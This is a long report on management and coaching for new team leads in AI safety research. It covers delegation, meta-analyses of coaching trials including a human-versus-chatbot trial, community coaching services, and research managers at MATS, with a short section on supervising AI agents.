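Kuhn had read several books that warned against micromanaging, so he gave his team full autonomy and assumed that anyone who got stuck would ask for help. Then he asked a junior engineer to write the design for a new feature. A few days later, the engineer was clearly lost. He didn't know how much detail to include or how to weigh the options against each other. He hadn't asked for help, perhaps because he didn't realise he was out of his depth, or because he thought Kuhn expected him to cope. They agreed that Kuhn would write the design and the engineer would build it, and the project went much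 better.

Kuhn now recommends matching supervision to "task-relevant maturity", meaning how experienced and independent someone is at a particular task. One senior engineer may be able to build a whole system alone but write documentation nobody can follow, while another may be excellent at finding obscure bugs but get lost on a vague project. So a lead can't choose one level of supervision for each person and use it for every task. Kuhn asks people whether they know how to do a task and what support they would like, then asks again after handing it over.

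*Managing to Change the World*, a handbook for nonprofit managers by Alison Green and Jerry Hauser, puts more weight on what a manager does after delegating a task. It advises managers to agree on expectations, stay engaged while the work is under way, and review the result. The guide for research managers at ERA draws on the book and advises delegating as much as possible.

The book is popular among research managers connected to effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of AI safety. Michael Aird's *Collection of collections of resources relevant to (research) management, mentorship, training, etc* gives Peter Wildeford's notes on the book as his usual top recommendation, and the EA Forum's *Management and mentoring* also lists them. Quite a few leads have probably read the notes but not the book. Aird and several colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities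 also took a course from The Management Center, which trains managers at nonprofits. He found it "fairly useful (though with some flaws)". These recommendations show that people like the advice, but nobody seems to have tested whether leads who follow it do better.

ERA's advice and Kuhn's could lead to the same decision about Lena, because how much a lead can delegate depends on what the other person can do. Staying engaged would also have helped Kuhn, who would have noticed on the first day, instead of several days later, that the engineer was struggling. The technical manager who demanded a written report every morning and evening was engaged, but he seems to have treated everyone on the team as a beginner.

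Kuhn's solution works less well in research. When he took over the design, the company got its feature and lost little. If a lead writes every experimental plan, Lena gets quick at running experiments but never practises choosing them, and research taste is the skill that employers find hardest to hire. Nanda reasonably advises newcomers to rely on a mentor's taste at first, but they eventually have to stop. A lead might write the first plan with Lena watching, have her draft the second, and let her run the third even if it looks a bit unpromising, as long as it takes only a week. It is also harder to tell when someone is lost in exploratory work, because even a competent researcher may have nothing to show for the first fortnight, so asking Lena what she has ruled out is more informative than asking whether she is on schedule.

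### When the team delegates to agents

Junior researchers now delegate too, to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, examines how the company's researchers use these agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

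If a team hands over 20 of the shorter tasks, about nine will come back finished, and somebody has to work out which ones. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A team of four would therefore generate about 23 workdays of agent activity a day, far more than a lead could inspect during one-to-ones. She has to rely on her team to check it, and her job becomes finding out how well they check. Few nonprofits will reach that volume soon, because the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $9,600 for a team of four.

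Kuhn's rule about matching supervision to the task also applies to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A researcher who has seen an agent do the first kind of work well may trust it too much with the second. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement, so choosing the project remains the lead's responsibility for now, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

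Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior ones do. Seniors notice bad design and tell the agent what to fix, while juniors often accept code that the team later has to rewrite. A lead should therefore ask Lena how she knows that the agent's result is right, and agree with her on the checks before she starts. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to place more value on research taste, judgement and people skills. Agents have improved a lot since late 2025, so the advantage of senior engineers may already be smaller.

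Researchers who use AI agents get early practice at part of a lead's job, because they have to describe clearly the result they want, decide what to delegate and check the work. But agents don't need career plans or take offence at blunt feedback, so a researcher can become very good at directing them and still avoid telling a colleague that his work isn't good enough.

New managers may also have fewer people to practise on. OpenAI asked 101 people how many colleagues they would hypothetically give up to have the most capable agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team, according to The Rundown AI. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then its latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Supervising a summer intern is one of the easier ways to start managing, because the project is small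 and the arrangement is temporary. If agents take over interns' work, more researchers will start by managing permanent staff.

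## How coaching works and what controlled trials find

Kuhn got much of his help as a new manager from his own manager, but many alignment organisations have nobody senior with time to give that help. They can instead pay an outside coach, who doesn't need to know the organisation or its research because the client works out most of the answers.

### A lead who avoids criticising

Ruth, the strong researcher who has just become a team lead, has a colleague, Daniel, who has missed three deadlines. She has said nothing about it, fixes his code on Sunday evenings, and is getting short-tempered with everyone else.

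The first step is *contracting*. Ruth, her director and the coach agree on six one-hour sessions over three months, and on what stays private. The director will hear whether Ruth attended, but not what she said. Ruth is unlikely to admit that she dreads a conversation if that might end up in her performance review.

Next they choose *goals*. Ruth says she wants to communicate better, and the coach asks what Daniel would notice if she did. After a few attempts, Ruth settles on two goals she can check. She will tell Daniel by the end of the month that his late code is holding up two other people, and from then on she will raise any problem within a week of noticing it. She also asks her team to rate, from 1 to 5, how quickly they find out when something is wrong with their work, and the average is 2.

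In the session, the coach asks what Ruth expects to happen if she speaks to Daniel. She thinks he'll be hurt and may leave. The coach asks what she would want in his place. Ruth remembers learning, a year late, that her supervisor had been unhappy with her thesis, and that she would rather have known then. She works out an opening sentence and says it aloud. The coach doesn't supply the sentence, though the trainer in Grill's course might have.

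The session ends with a *commitment* from Ruth to talk to Daniel on Thursday and send the coach one line about it on Friday. On Thursday she tells him it would be great to have the code soon, if he gets a chance. On Friday she has to report this, and she and the coach spend the next session on why she backed off. Her second attempt goes better, and Daniel tells her he has been waiting five weeks for access to a dataset, which she can arrange in an afternoon.

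Halfway through and at the end, they *review* the goals. Ruth has raised four of the last five problems within a week, and the team's average rating is up to 3.5. If nothing had changed by the third session, that would have been the time to change the goal or the coach.

A therapist treats people with a disorder or serious distress, and would be a better choice than a coach if fear of conflict kept Ruth awake at night or affected the rest of her life. A mentor would tell her how he once dealt with someone like Daniel. A consultant would interview the team and give the director a recommendation, perhaps a new system of deadlines. Coaches do give some advice, so the boundaries between these roles are blurry, but they affect which studies count as evidence about coaching. In their meta-analysis *What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, De Haan and Nilsson (2023) left out more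 than 100 trials of health coaching and several of mentoring because the helper in those trials mostly instructs.

### What the meta-analyses find

*Does Coaching Work?* (Theeboom, Beersma and van Vianen, 2013) pooled 18 studies and found benefits on all five kinds of outcome it examined. Studies with a control group showed smaller effects than those without one. Most of the 18 studies relied entirely on self-reports.

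Jones, Woods and Guillaume (2016) objected that some of those studies took place outside work. Their own meta-analysis of 17 studies also found a moderate benefit, and no significant difference between studies with and without a comparison group, according to *Workplace coaching* (Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues, 2023). Burt and Talati (2017) included only studies that had a control group and measured everyone before and after. Their estimate was somewhat smaller than Theeboom's but still moderate.

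Cannon-Bowers and colleagues then looked at papers published after 2014 and found 11 they could use. One, on police officers, had an effect size of 3.52, so they dropped it as an outlier. The rest averaged 0.43.

De Haan and Nilsson used only randomised trials, 36 of them with 2,528 people in total. They found an overall effect size of 0.59, which would put the average person with a coach ahead of about 72% of people without one.

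| Outcome | Theeboom and colleagues | De Haan and Nilsson |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Performance and skills | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Attitudes to work and career | 0.54 | – |
| Coping | 0.43 | – |
| Preparedness, such as self-confidence | – | 0.42 |

The randomised trials show larger effects than the mixed set, which is odd because stricter designs usually find smaller ones. Many of the trials are very small, and small trials with unremarkable results often go unpublished.

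The effects also vary widely around the average. De Haan and Nilsson calculated a 95% prediction interval of −0.19 to 1.38, meaning that the effect of a new coaching programme should fall within that range 19 times out of 20. They had predicted that the whole interval would lie above zero, and they call the hypothesis "clearly supported" even though the interval extends below zero. The average effect is clearly positive, but an organisation that starts its own programme can't be sure of benefiting. Only seven samples covered leaders, the group most relevant here. Their average effect was 0.54, with a margin of error that just reaches zero.

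### Ratings by other people

De Haan and Nilsson found an effect of 0.62 when clients rated themselves and 0.29 when bosses, colleagues or other observers rated them, a significant difference. At 0.29, the average client does better than about 61% of people without a coach, an improvement a team could easily miss.

Individual trials with leaders fit this pattern only roughly. One compared subordinates' ratings of 15 senior managers who had a coach with ratings of 15 who didn't, and found an effect of 0.15. Another gave outside coaches to 26 of 52 school principals, collected feedback from the people around them, and found an effect of 0.27. Neither effect is clearly different from zero. Two more trials collected self-ratings as well as colleagues' ratings, and found effects of 0.43 and 0.86.

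The syntheses also disagree. In Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' data, ratings by clients' managers showed an effect of 0.50, slightly above the 0.41 from self-ratings. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of workplace coaching*, likewise found larger effects when other people rated performance. But these managers usually know who has had a coach, and may have arranged it, so they have some reason to look for improvement. The people who report to the client are better placed to notice whether she gives clearer feedback. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found only one study that asked them, and it showed an effect of 0.24 but was far too small to be conclusive.

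Objective measures do little to resolve this. De Haan and Nilsson's analysis found the largest effect on these measures, at 0.89, but they think a single study inflated the figure. That study tested nurses' life-support skills after coaching from their own managers. In several other trials, surgeons coached medical students in surgery, which is closer to teaching and has little to do with whether Ruth will speak to Daniel.

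### Missing trials and waiting lists

Journals' preference for positive results distorts the evidence from small trials most, because a small trial can find a huge effect by luck. De Haan and Nilsson found bigger effects in small trials than in large ones. They used a standard method that estimates how many trials are missing and fills them in, which added 16 trials and cut the overall effect from 0.59 to 0.32.

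The corrected figure is rough. The method assumes that missing trials explain the pattern, but small trials may also have used keener coaches. The correction also depends on each trial's margin of error, and some of those look strange. For example, the study of 120 nurses has almost as wide a margin as one of 16 medical students. The true average effect on the kinds of outcomes published trials report is probably between 0.3 and 0.6. The 0.29 from observers has not been corrected this way, so the effect that colleagues can see may be even smaller.

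Another problem is that comparison groups often get nothing, or a place on a waiting list. Ruth's coach gives her six hours to think about her team, an interested listener and a sign that her employer thinks she is worth the money. A trial that compares her with someone who gets none of these can't separate their effects from the effect of the coach's skill. A waiting list may even hold people back, since somebody who expects a coach in June might put off a hard conversation until then. A fairer trial would give the comparison group six hours with a sympathetic colleague, which costs much less.

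### A trial with 114 leaders

In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) tested human and chatbot coaches on middle and senior managers, nearly all from one international education company. In May 2024 they randomly assigned 38 managers to a human coach, 37 to a chatbot, and 39 to a waiting list for a human coach in June. The human coaches had 14.5 years' experience on average. Both kinds of coaching were meant to take an hour a week for four weeks.

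The chatbot used text messages on WhatsApp. It followed a script based on goal-setting theory, and a language model wrote questions to suit what the leader had said.

Each leader named two goals at the start and later rated their progress on them. The table gives effect sizes at the end of May, compared with the waiting-list group.

| Outcome | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 |
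| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Stress (lower is better) | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| Hardiness in the face of setbacks | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Every result for the human coaches is statistically significant except hardiness, while the chatbot's only significant result is for self-efficacy. The waiting-list leaders also made significant progress on their first goal when they got their own coaches in June, which is a useful second test of the coaching.

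The chatbot's result on self-efficacy is probably due to chance. The leaders who used it gained almost nothing over the month (0.05), so the gap must come mainly from the waiting-list group, which either started lower or declined. De Haan and colleagues dismiss the chatbot's result for roughly this reason. But they compared the human coaches with the same waiting list, so the 0.58 is also somewhat doubtful, even though they report that further analysis confirmed it.

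All the outcomes in the table are self-ratings. For the 81 leaders who allowed it, the researchers also asked line managers to rate progress on the goals, but they didn't use those ratings in the main comparison between groups. The managers' ratings correlated only weakly with the leaders' own (0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second).

There are other reasons for caution. The leaders volunteered, and most were distant colleagues of de Haan, who personally followed up with them to collect their questionnaires. He works at a coaching centre, and the trial accepted that centre's accreditation as one of the qualifications for its coaches. The team didn't register its analysis in advance. Four weeks is also a short time to change how someone leads.

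### Can an AI system do the coaching?

In this trial the chatbot's main weakness was that people didn't use it much. Leaders averaged just under five sessions of 18 minutes, or about an hour and a half of the four hours on offer. Twelve of the 37 barely used it or never started, and four of those twelve asked for a human instead. Only one person in the human group failed to take up the coaching, perhaps because it's harder to skip a video call when someone is waiting.

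Among the 25 who did use the chatbot, the effect on the first goal was 0.42. This wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.7 and could easily miss one of 0.4. The main tests compare each kind of coach with the waiting list, not with each other. Judging from the averages in the paper, the human coaches beat the chatbot by roughly 0.4 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second, and with groups this small only the second difference would be statistically significant. So the human coaches probably did better, but it's unclear by how much.

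De Haan and colleagues describe two other trials that help explain the result. In 2022 Terblanche and colleagues found that a simpler chatbot did help students reach their goals over a longer period, though it didn't improve their wellbeing. In 2025 Barger randomly assigned 81 students to a human coach, a human posing as an AI coach with an avatar and a distorted voice, or no coach. Students did about as well with the disguised coach as with the undisguised one, so believing that a coach is an AI doesn't by itself seem to make coaching less effective.

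The chatbot in the 2026 paper dates from May 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. A current model can remember earlier sessions and play Daniel fairly convincingly so that Ruth can practise. Better conversation might bring more people back, or they might ignore the new chatbot as they did the old one. A lead can try one for almost nothing, and a weekly appointment with a colleague to report what she did would prevent some of the dropout.

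### Which part of coaching does the work?

Ruth's case illustrates four possible explanations for why coaching helps. Her goal was specific enough to act on. She had to account for herself on Friday. After one hard conversation had gone well, she believed she could manage another, a belief psychologists call self-efficacy. And she trusted the coach enough to admit that she had backed off.

*Goal-setting* appears to have the most support, because goals show the largest effects in both columns of the table of meta-analyses, but this may only mean that people readily report progress on goals they chose themselves. A better test is to compare coaching organised around goals with coaching organised around open discussion. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found no real difference between them, with effects of 0.39 for goals and 0.45 for open discussion. However, only two studies tested open discussion,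 and most papers described the coaching too briefly to classify easily. Williams and Lowman compared the two approaches in a single randomised trial of middle managers, and open discussion again did slightly better, but again within the margin of error.

Accountability is part of the theory of goal-focused coaching, but none of these syntheses isolates its effect. A trial could easily test it by giving two groups the same coach and asking only one group to report back between sessions. If reporting back accounted for most of the benefit, two new leads could get that benefit by reporting to each other.

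Coaching seems to raise self-efficacy. Wang and colleagues put the effect at 0.59, close to the doubtful 0.58 in the 2026 trial. It's less clear whether the extra confidence changes what people do. Leaders in that trial who were more hopeful and confident at the start reported more success later, but the analysis included people who had no coach yet, and hopeful people may just rate themselves higher.

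Many coaches would say their relationship with the client matters most. Researchers measure it by asking whether client and coach agree on the goals and tasks, and whether they trust each other. Clients who report a good relationship also tend to report good results, but a client who is pleased with the coaching will probably rate both highly. According to de Haan and colleagues, the strength of the relationship predicts how well coaching goes overall but not how results vary from session to session, which weakens the case that the relationship causes the results.

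Their own 2026 analysis found that relationship scores predicted success on goals, but it included leaders on the waiting list, who scored very low because they had no coach. The scores therefore largely reflect who had been given a human coach, which makes the finding of limited use. Still, trust is easy to check. De Haan and colleagues advise against matching people by personality or background, and suggest that the client decide after a first conversation with a coach.

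More sessions don't seem to produce better results. All four meta-analyses that examined this, from Theeboom's to De Haan and Nilsson's, found no clear overall effect of the number of sessions. The trials De Haan and Nilsson analysed ranged from one to 16 sessions, and results were stable between four and eight. Perhaps coach and client fit the work to the time they have. People may also report a benefit just because they've had a coach, though Cannon-Bowers and colleagues consider this explanation possible but unlikely. A new lead could start with four sessions and pay for more only if something has changed.

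Expensive external coaches may not be necessary either. Jones and colleagues found that internal coaches did better than external ones, while De Haan and Nilsson found no significant difference. An internal coach would need to have no say over Ruth's pay or promotion, which may rule out everybody in an organisation of 15 people.

### Coaching for scientists and doctors

Researchers have run few controlled trials of one-to-one coaching for scientists. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues include a study of 15 health researchers who had online coaching to manage stress and balance work and life. The effect on self-ratings was 0.42, which was not quite statistically significant. Doctors are the next closest group, since they are also busy specialists who answer for other people's work. In two trials in De Haan and Nilsson's data, doctors worked with experienced executive coaches. The effects on self-ratings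 of things like burnout and distress were 0.12 in one trial and 0.56 in the other.

*Grant writing coaching groups* is the trial with the best measure of scientific success. It followed 367 American biomedical researchers, 271 of them faculty and the rest postdocs, in 76 groups. The organisers checked public databases 30 months later to see who had won a grant. Everyone got five months of group coaching, and some also had access to a one-to-one coach for another 18 months. The organisers also involved participants' scientific mentors, following a set structure for some participants but not others.

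Of all participants, 69% applied for a national grant and 32% won one. Because everyone received coaching, we can't tell how many would have won without it. The extra coaching made no difference to how many people applied. Among faculty, those whose mentors took part in a structured way had 1.87 times the odds of winning a grant. This suggests that help from someone who knows the science adds something to coaching, at least when the task is to write about science. Similarly, a new lead who can't decide which project to stop may get more help from a senior researcher than from a coach.

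### From the lead's goals to the team's work

People with a coach report more progress on their goals and less stress than people without one. That finding has held up in randomised trials, even if the published figures are too high. Changes in behaviour that other people can see are smaller and less certain. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, none of which measured results for the organisation, such as sales or staff turnover. At least one large trial of management training counted the clothes each team produced, but these syntheses include no equivalent trial of coaching.

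Two studies that De Haan and Nilsson describe are more relevant, but both lost their random assignment partway through as people dropped out and employers intervened. In one, 54 new managers at a multinational retailer had outside coaches, and their bosses rated them 0.6 standard deviations higher than 49 new managers without coaches. These managers were at the same stage as a new team lead, but the two groups may have differed in ways other than coaching. In the other study, 36 founders of German technology firms got state-funded coaching and did no better than 57 others on any measure of their ability to keep a company going.

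Neither study recorded how long the new managers or founders would have taken to reach the same level alone. For now, a lead with a specific problem, such as a conversation she keeps putting off, has fairly good reason to try a few sessions, but a director can't yet know whether paying for them will lead to more or better research.

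## Coaching services used by AI safety researchers

The *Advisors* page on AISafety.com lists people who give free guidance calls, and in March 2026 it marked 19 of them as active. Fifteen mainly help people plan a career or find a way to contribute. Three others cover grants and tax, mathematics and coding, and law. The only one of much use to a new team lead is Sync Coaching, which covers personal effectiveness and getting along as a team.

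Coaches in general aren't scarce, but people seem to like the idea of support more than they use it. A coach commenting on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) said that MentNav, a directory for the effective-altruist community, lists 80 therapists and coaches. The commenter, who had coached for nearly five years, had received only about a dozen enquiries from that community outside its conferences, and took on fewer than half of those people. This coach admits to not chasing business, but Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-led therapy groups and planned to give AI safety priority in a round starting in November 2026, also says its main difficulty is reaching people. By contrast, according to MentNav's *2025 Mental Health Navigator Update*, the directory grew out of a survey in which 30% of 303 people thought such a service could help them.

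Most of what is on offer concerns wellbeing, careers or productivity, which any researcher might want help with. Fewer coaches concentrate on leadership.

### Barnett's trial with twelve leaders

Tee Barnett, a coach who had co-founded the nonprofit Rethink Charity, gave free trial coaching to executive directors, senior managers and other influential people in effective altruism between November 2021 and February 2022. He planned 15 trials and reported in *Underinvestment at the top* (2022) that 12 produced usable data. Of the other three, one never began, one ended early, and one was excluded because the client had also worked with a second coach. None of the nine participants he names led an alignment research team.

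Nearly all participants had four sessions, and the average total was about six and a half hours. They chose the topics, which were often self-doubt, funders or a colleague they found difficult. Some were struggling to put their team's output ahead of their own, which most new leads have to do. One participant handled an important conversation with an employee differently and thought it went much better.

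Afterwards Barnett asked them to put numbers on the benefit:

| Question | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant worth as much to them as the coaching | $5,879 | $2,000 | $350 to $30,000 |
| What they would have paid themselves if they earned two to five times as much | $2,619 | $1,700 | $125 to $10,000 |
| Change in how much they accomplished over the past month | 13% | 5% | 3% to 75% |

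The medians are the better guide because single large answers raise the means. Without the $30,000 answer, the mean in the first row falls to $3,686, and without the 75% answer, the mean in the last row falls to about 8%. The trials cost roughly $27,000, or $2,250 for each of the 12 participants, so the median participant valued the coaching at slightly less than it cost. In a 160-hour month, a 5% gain is eight hours, not much more than the sessions took. The time was therefore well spent only if the gain lasted, and Barnett didn't follow up to check whether it did.

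He puts more trust in what people did next. Eleven of the 12 wanted to continue, ten were interested in paying something, and four would have considered the full price. By early April 2022, six had started paid or subsidised sessions. Busy people don't usually give more time to something they found useless, but they might continue with coaching they enjoyed even if it didn't make them better leaders.

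The trial had no comparison group, and Barnett left participants to judge how much of any change was due to the coaching. They were answering Barnett, their own coach, and most gave him a public testimonial. He didn't ask the people who worked for them. When a reader suggested an outside evaluator, Barnett was interested but worried that an evaluator might put too much weight on the numbers. He says that he doesn't take the dollar figures literally, and that generalizing from a good trial to the whole community may be "an inferential bridge too far".

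He could have drawn lots to decide who started in November and who waited until January, then surveyed everyone at the end of December. With 12 people, only a huge effect would have been detectable, but repeating the design over several rounds would have begun to provide enough data to detect smaller ones.

### Training more coaches

Barnett later set up a six-month programme to train coaches. The trainees worked with real clients, and senior coaches supervised them, partly by reviewing recordings that clients had agreed to. Clients could also send the programme anonymous feedback.

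To find those clients, Barnett offered a free matching service. An applicant filled in a short form, up to three of the nine coaches got in touch for a free introductory call, and the applicant chose one or none. Coaching cost $50 to $100 an hour for the first three months, so six hours would have cost Ruth's director $300 to $600.

However, not all nine coaches would have suited Ruth. One specialised in becoming a manager, delegating and giving feedback, but wasn't taking new clients. Another offered management as one subject among many. The rest mostly worked on habits, emotions, relationships and finding a purpose, with specialities including meditation, dating and recovery from addiction. Their coaching may be worth paying for, but it won't teach her to run one-to-one meetings.

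Certificates don't help much with choosing a coach. Barnett has none from an official body; he learned from a course, from senior coaches and therapists, and from practice. He thinks the big certifying organisations mostly take beginners "from 0 to 0.1". Daniel Kestenholz, another coach in the community, sees certification as proof of a minimum level of skill and suggests looking at what kinds of clients a coach has worked with. Ruth could ask how many first-time managers the coach has coached, and what changed for them.

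### Bye's client data

Lynette Bye has published figures on many more clients than Barnett has, and her clients' work is closer to alignment research. She started coaching effective altruists in 2017, after working in a psychology laboratory that studies self-control. In *Impact Report for Effective Altruism Coaching* (2019), she wrote that about half her clients at the time worked on existential risks, mostly AI safety and policy. Some were at DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation.

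She is a productivity coach. She and a client look for what is holding the client back, try a fix such as a concrete weekly goal or a protected block of time, and adjust it at the next call. One academic estimated that her coaching gave him 20 more hours of deep work a month.

In the 2019 report, clients estimated that they had gained an average of 16 productive hours a month. In Bye's *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, the average had risen to 25. For 24 clients, she could also subtract the total hours they reported before coaching from the total they reported afterwards. The average gain by this method was 28 hours, with individual results ranging from 40 hours fewer to 130 more. The averages of 25 and 28 are close, but both rely on the same people's estimates, and hardly any of them had tracked their time.

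The average value that clients put on four sessions rose from $1,522 to $6,857, but the median rose only from $800 to about $1,000. A few very large answers, including one of $100,000, must account for most of the increase in the average.

The response rate to Bye's survey also fell, from 81% of clients who started in 2018 to 43% of those who started in 2020. She had stopped chasing people for replies, partly because it seemed odd to ask so much of paying customers. If satisfied clients are more likely to reply, the later figures overstate the benefits of her coaching. Her usual survey gave a net promoter score of 36, while a separate one that she sent to her mailing list and some former clients gave 9. Only 14 respondents to the second survey had stopped coaching more than a month earlier, and they reported 11 extra hours a month.

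She openly acknowledges the other problems, including clients' wish to please her and regression to the mean. A reader suggested comparing clients with people she had no room for, but she said she tried to take everyone who was a good fit, so there was no comparable group.

Extra productive hours are a poor measure of how much coaching helps a team lead. If Ruth spends an afternoon getting Daniel access to his dataset, she loses four hours of focused work but saves him five weeks. Bye's clients mentioned better prioritisation more than twice as often as working more, and better prioritisation should be more useful to a lead who has to decide what to drop. But Bye doesn't specialise in helping clients deal with other people. On her website, *What's holding you back?*, she contrasts her approach with that of coaches who focus on relationships, and warns that she is blunt.

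She took up AI journalism full-time at the start of 2024. Her website still listed coaching in July 2025, at $200 for 50 minutes, with lower rates for people who couldn't afford that.

### Conflict within a team

When a conflict involves two people, it can help for a coach to meet with both of them together. A coach who met only with Ruth could not have learned that Daniel had been waiting five weeks for the dataset, however skilful the questions, because Ruth didn't know.

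In *Team Conflict Counseling for AI Safety Orgs* (2025), Severin Seehrich offers counselling to AI safety organisations with team conflicts. An organisation can ask for a session with the whole team, mediation between two people, or coaching for one person in a difficult situation. Seehrich promises to stay neutral and not impose solutions, and also runs workshops on feedback and communication for teams that aren't in conflict yet. The price is €10 to €100 an hour, depending on the organisation's budget. Seehrich's counselling certificate covered a method for team conflicts in schools and similar settings.

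The offer listed qualifications but no results, and the only evidence of skill is that one reader vouched for it. In an earlier post, *Should I train to become a mediator for the EA ecosystem*, Seehrich plausibly argued that organisations run like start-ups leave plenty of room for friction. Mediation probably works better between two leads who disagree than between a lead and someone who reports to her. A neutral mediator can't decide whether Daniel's late code is a performance problem, and Daniel may not speak freely in front of the person who writes his review.

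### Who pays

Employers are the obvious funders of coaching, since they benefit when a lead improves. By 2020 Bye had arrangements to coach staff at several organisations, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Training for Good offered four one-hour sessions with Barnett, Kestenholz or Steve Thompson. It expected people with a budget from their employer to pay $175 a session and let everyone else pay what they liked, including nothing. It was one of the few services to name leadership skills among its aims.

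People seem reluctant to spend their own money on coaching. Barnett asked his participants an optional question about paying out of pocket, and the median answer was $150 an hour. That comes to about $970 for a typical trial, or half the median cash grant. He suspects that some effective altruists fear others will judge them for spending on themselves. Some funders told him that the best people are already well paid and would buy coaching if it were worth having. He replied that many of his participants hadn't known what coaching could do for them until they tried it. This is a decent argument for subsidizing someone's first few sessions, but not for a permanent subsidy.

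Grants have often covered part of the cost of coaching. In 2018 Bye's practice received about $40,000 in grants and $30,000 from clients, and in 2019 she charged 80% of clients less than the full rate. She now thanks her funders for supporting her "in the early days", so clients and employers presumably now cover most of the cost.

AI Safety Support, a project that depended on grants and helped people enter the field, offered free health coaching paid for by a donation. According to *Free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety*, a coach named Shay helped people with problems such as fatigue and knee pain. The project shut down in July 2023, though the Australian charity behind it planned to keep supporting other projects. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, explained in the comments on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* that it had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term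 Future Fund, and that he was burnt out by then. One donor could have paid for another year but took the fund's silence as a sign of doubts about the project, when the fund was actually short of money itself.

Jared Lucas sought funding for *Transformational Coaching for AI Alignment Researchers* on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund, but raised nothing. He proposed three months of one-to-one coaching for 15 to 20 alignment researchers whose employers offered no such support. He promised less burnout, clearer thinking, and better retention and output across the field. He had coached 20 people over the previous three years.

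Lucas planned to track results through feedback, testimonials and clients' own reflections, which wouldn't show a funder whether more researchers stayed in the field. To find that out, he would have needed to check a year later which clients were still there and compare them with similar people who hadn't had coaching. He answered the form's question about how the project might fail by saying that too few researchers might hear about it or sign up, but he didn't mention that those who signed up might get nothing out of it.

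### Insiders and outsiders

Many of these coaches belong to the community they serve. Kathleen, for example, says in *Be happier at work* that she was an AI forecasting researcher at Open Philanthropy before she became a coach. Clients don't have to explain to an insider what interpretability is or why they are worried about the next five years. Barnett's clients complained that earlier coaches and therapists had used up sessions learning this background. Bye says she won't dismiss a client's wish to have more impact or automatically tell them to work less.

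That last quality could also be a weakness. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* describes a survey of 80 people working on AI safety and other high-impact causes, in which 68% had trouble switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. Some of them may need a coach who doesn't see their working hours as normal. An insider may also start giving advice instead of coaching. Barnett told clients what he had gathered about funders, which was probably useful, but a well-connected friend could have done the same.

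Bye wrote in a reply to a reader that another good productivity coach could provide much of the same benefit, though an insider is more likely to help with big life decisions. No trial has compared insiders with other coaches. Managers in every industry have problems like Daniel's missed deadlines, so for that Ruth should probably prefer someone who has coached many new managers, even if they don't know the alignment field. If she is wondering whether to give up leading and go back to research, it helps if the coach knows what jobs the field has.

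### Confidentiality in a small field

An outside coach also has fewer people to tell about a client's problems. Barnett found that clients were relieved to say things they couldn't say to anyone involved, and they valued his being outside their professional and social circles. That separation is hard to guarantee when people in the field go to the same conferences. The coach in his training programme who specialised in new managers worked in people operations at Open Philanthropy, which funds many AI safety organisations. A director might hesitate to tell a funder's employee, however discreet, that her team was in serious trouble.

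Bye promises not to reveal who her clients are or what they say, except in cases such as a legal requirement or imminent harm. After becoming a reporter, she added on her page *AI Journalist* that she won't write about anything from coaching. The same page discloses that her partner works at Google DeepMind, which may matter to clients who work there or at a competitor.

Barnett leaves out names when he discusses difficult cases with his own coaches. This is good practice, but it can't prevent every leak, because a description such as "a new lead in London whose second hire has just quit" may fit only one person. He also warns that coaching several people on the same team can cause trouble, though he says he has done it without problems. If Ruth's coach also sees Daniel, the coach may know that he is looking for another job and be unable to tell her. Before the first session, Ruth should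 ask whether the coach works with anyone else at her organisation or its funders, and who the coach discusses clients with.

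## What research managers do in alignment fellowships

MATS gives each fellow a research manager, while a team lead who wants a coach has to find one, arrange payment and ask who else the coach talks to. The research manager usually talks to the fellow's mentor as well, which makes the help more useful but gives the fellow a reason to be careful about what they share.

### From optional coaching to weekly check-ins

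In winter 2022–23, MATS, which then called its fellows scholars, introduced optional one-to-one sessions called Scholar Support. By the following summer it had five coaches, who helped with research plans, careers, productivity and communication. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* why fellows needed someone besides a mentor. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week to talk to fellows, and they spent it on technical questions. Mentors also helped to decide who could stay on after the main programme, so a fellow who had procrastinated for two weeks had good reason not to tell them. The coaches therefore didn't share what fellows told them with mentors, a separation MATS called an air gap.

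Fellows had to book these sessions themselves. Of the 60 fellows that summer, 11 never did and 14 went only once, while 10 accounted for half of all the hours. Those 10 may have needed the most help, but someone who is stuck and embarrassed about it may not book at all. The coaches also rarely met the mentors, so they could miss a change in what a mentor wanted. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so if both fellows had misunderstood the same instruction, nobody was well placed to notice.

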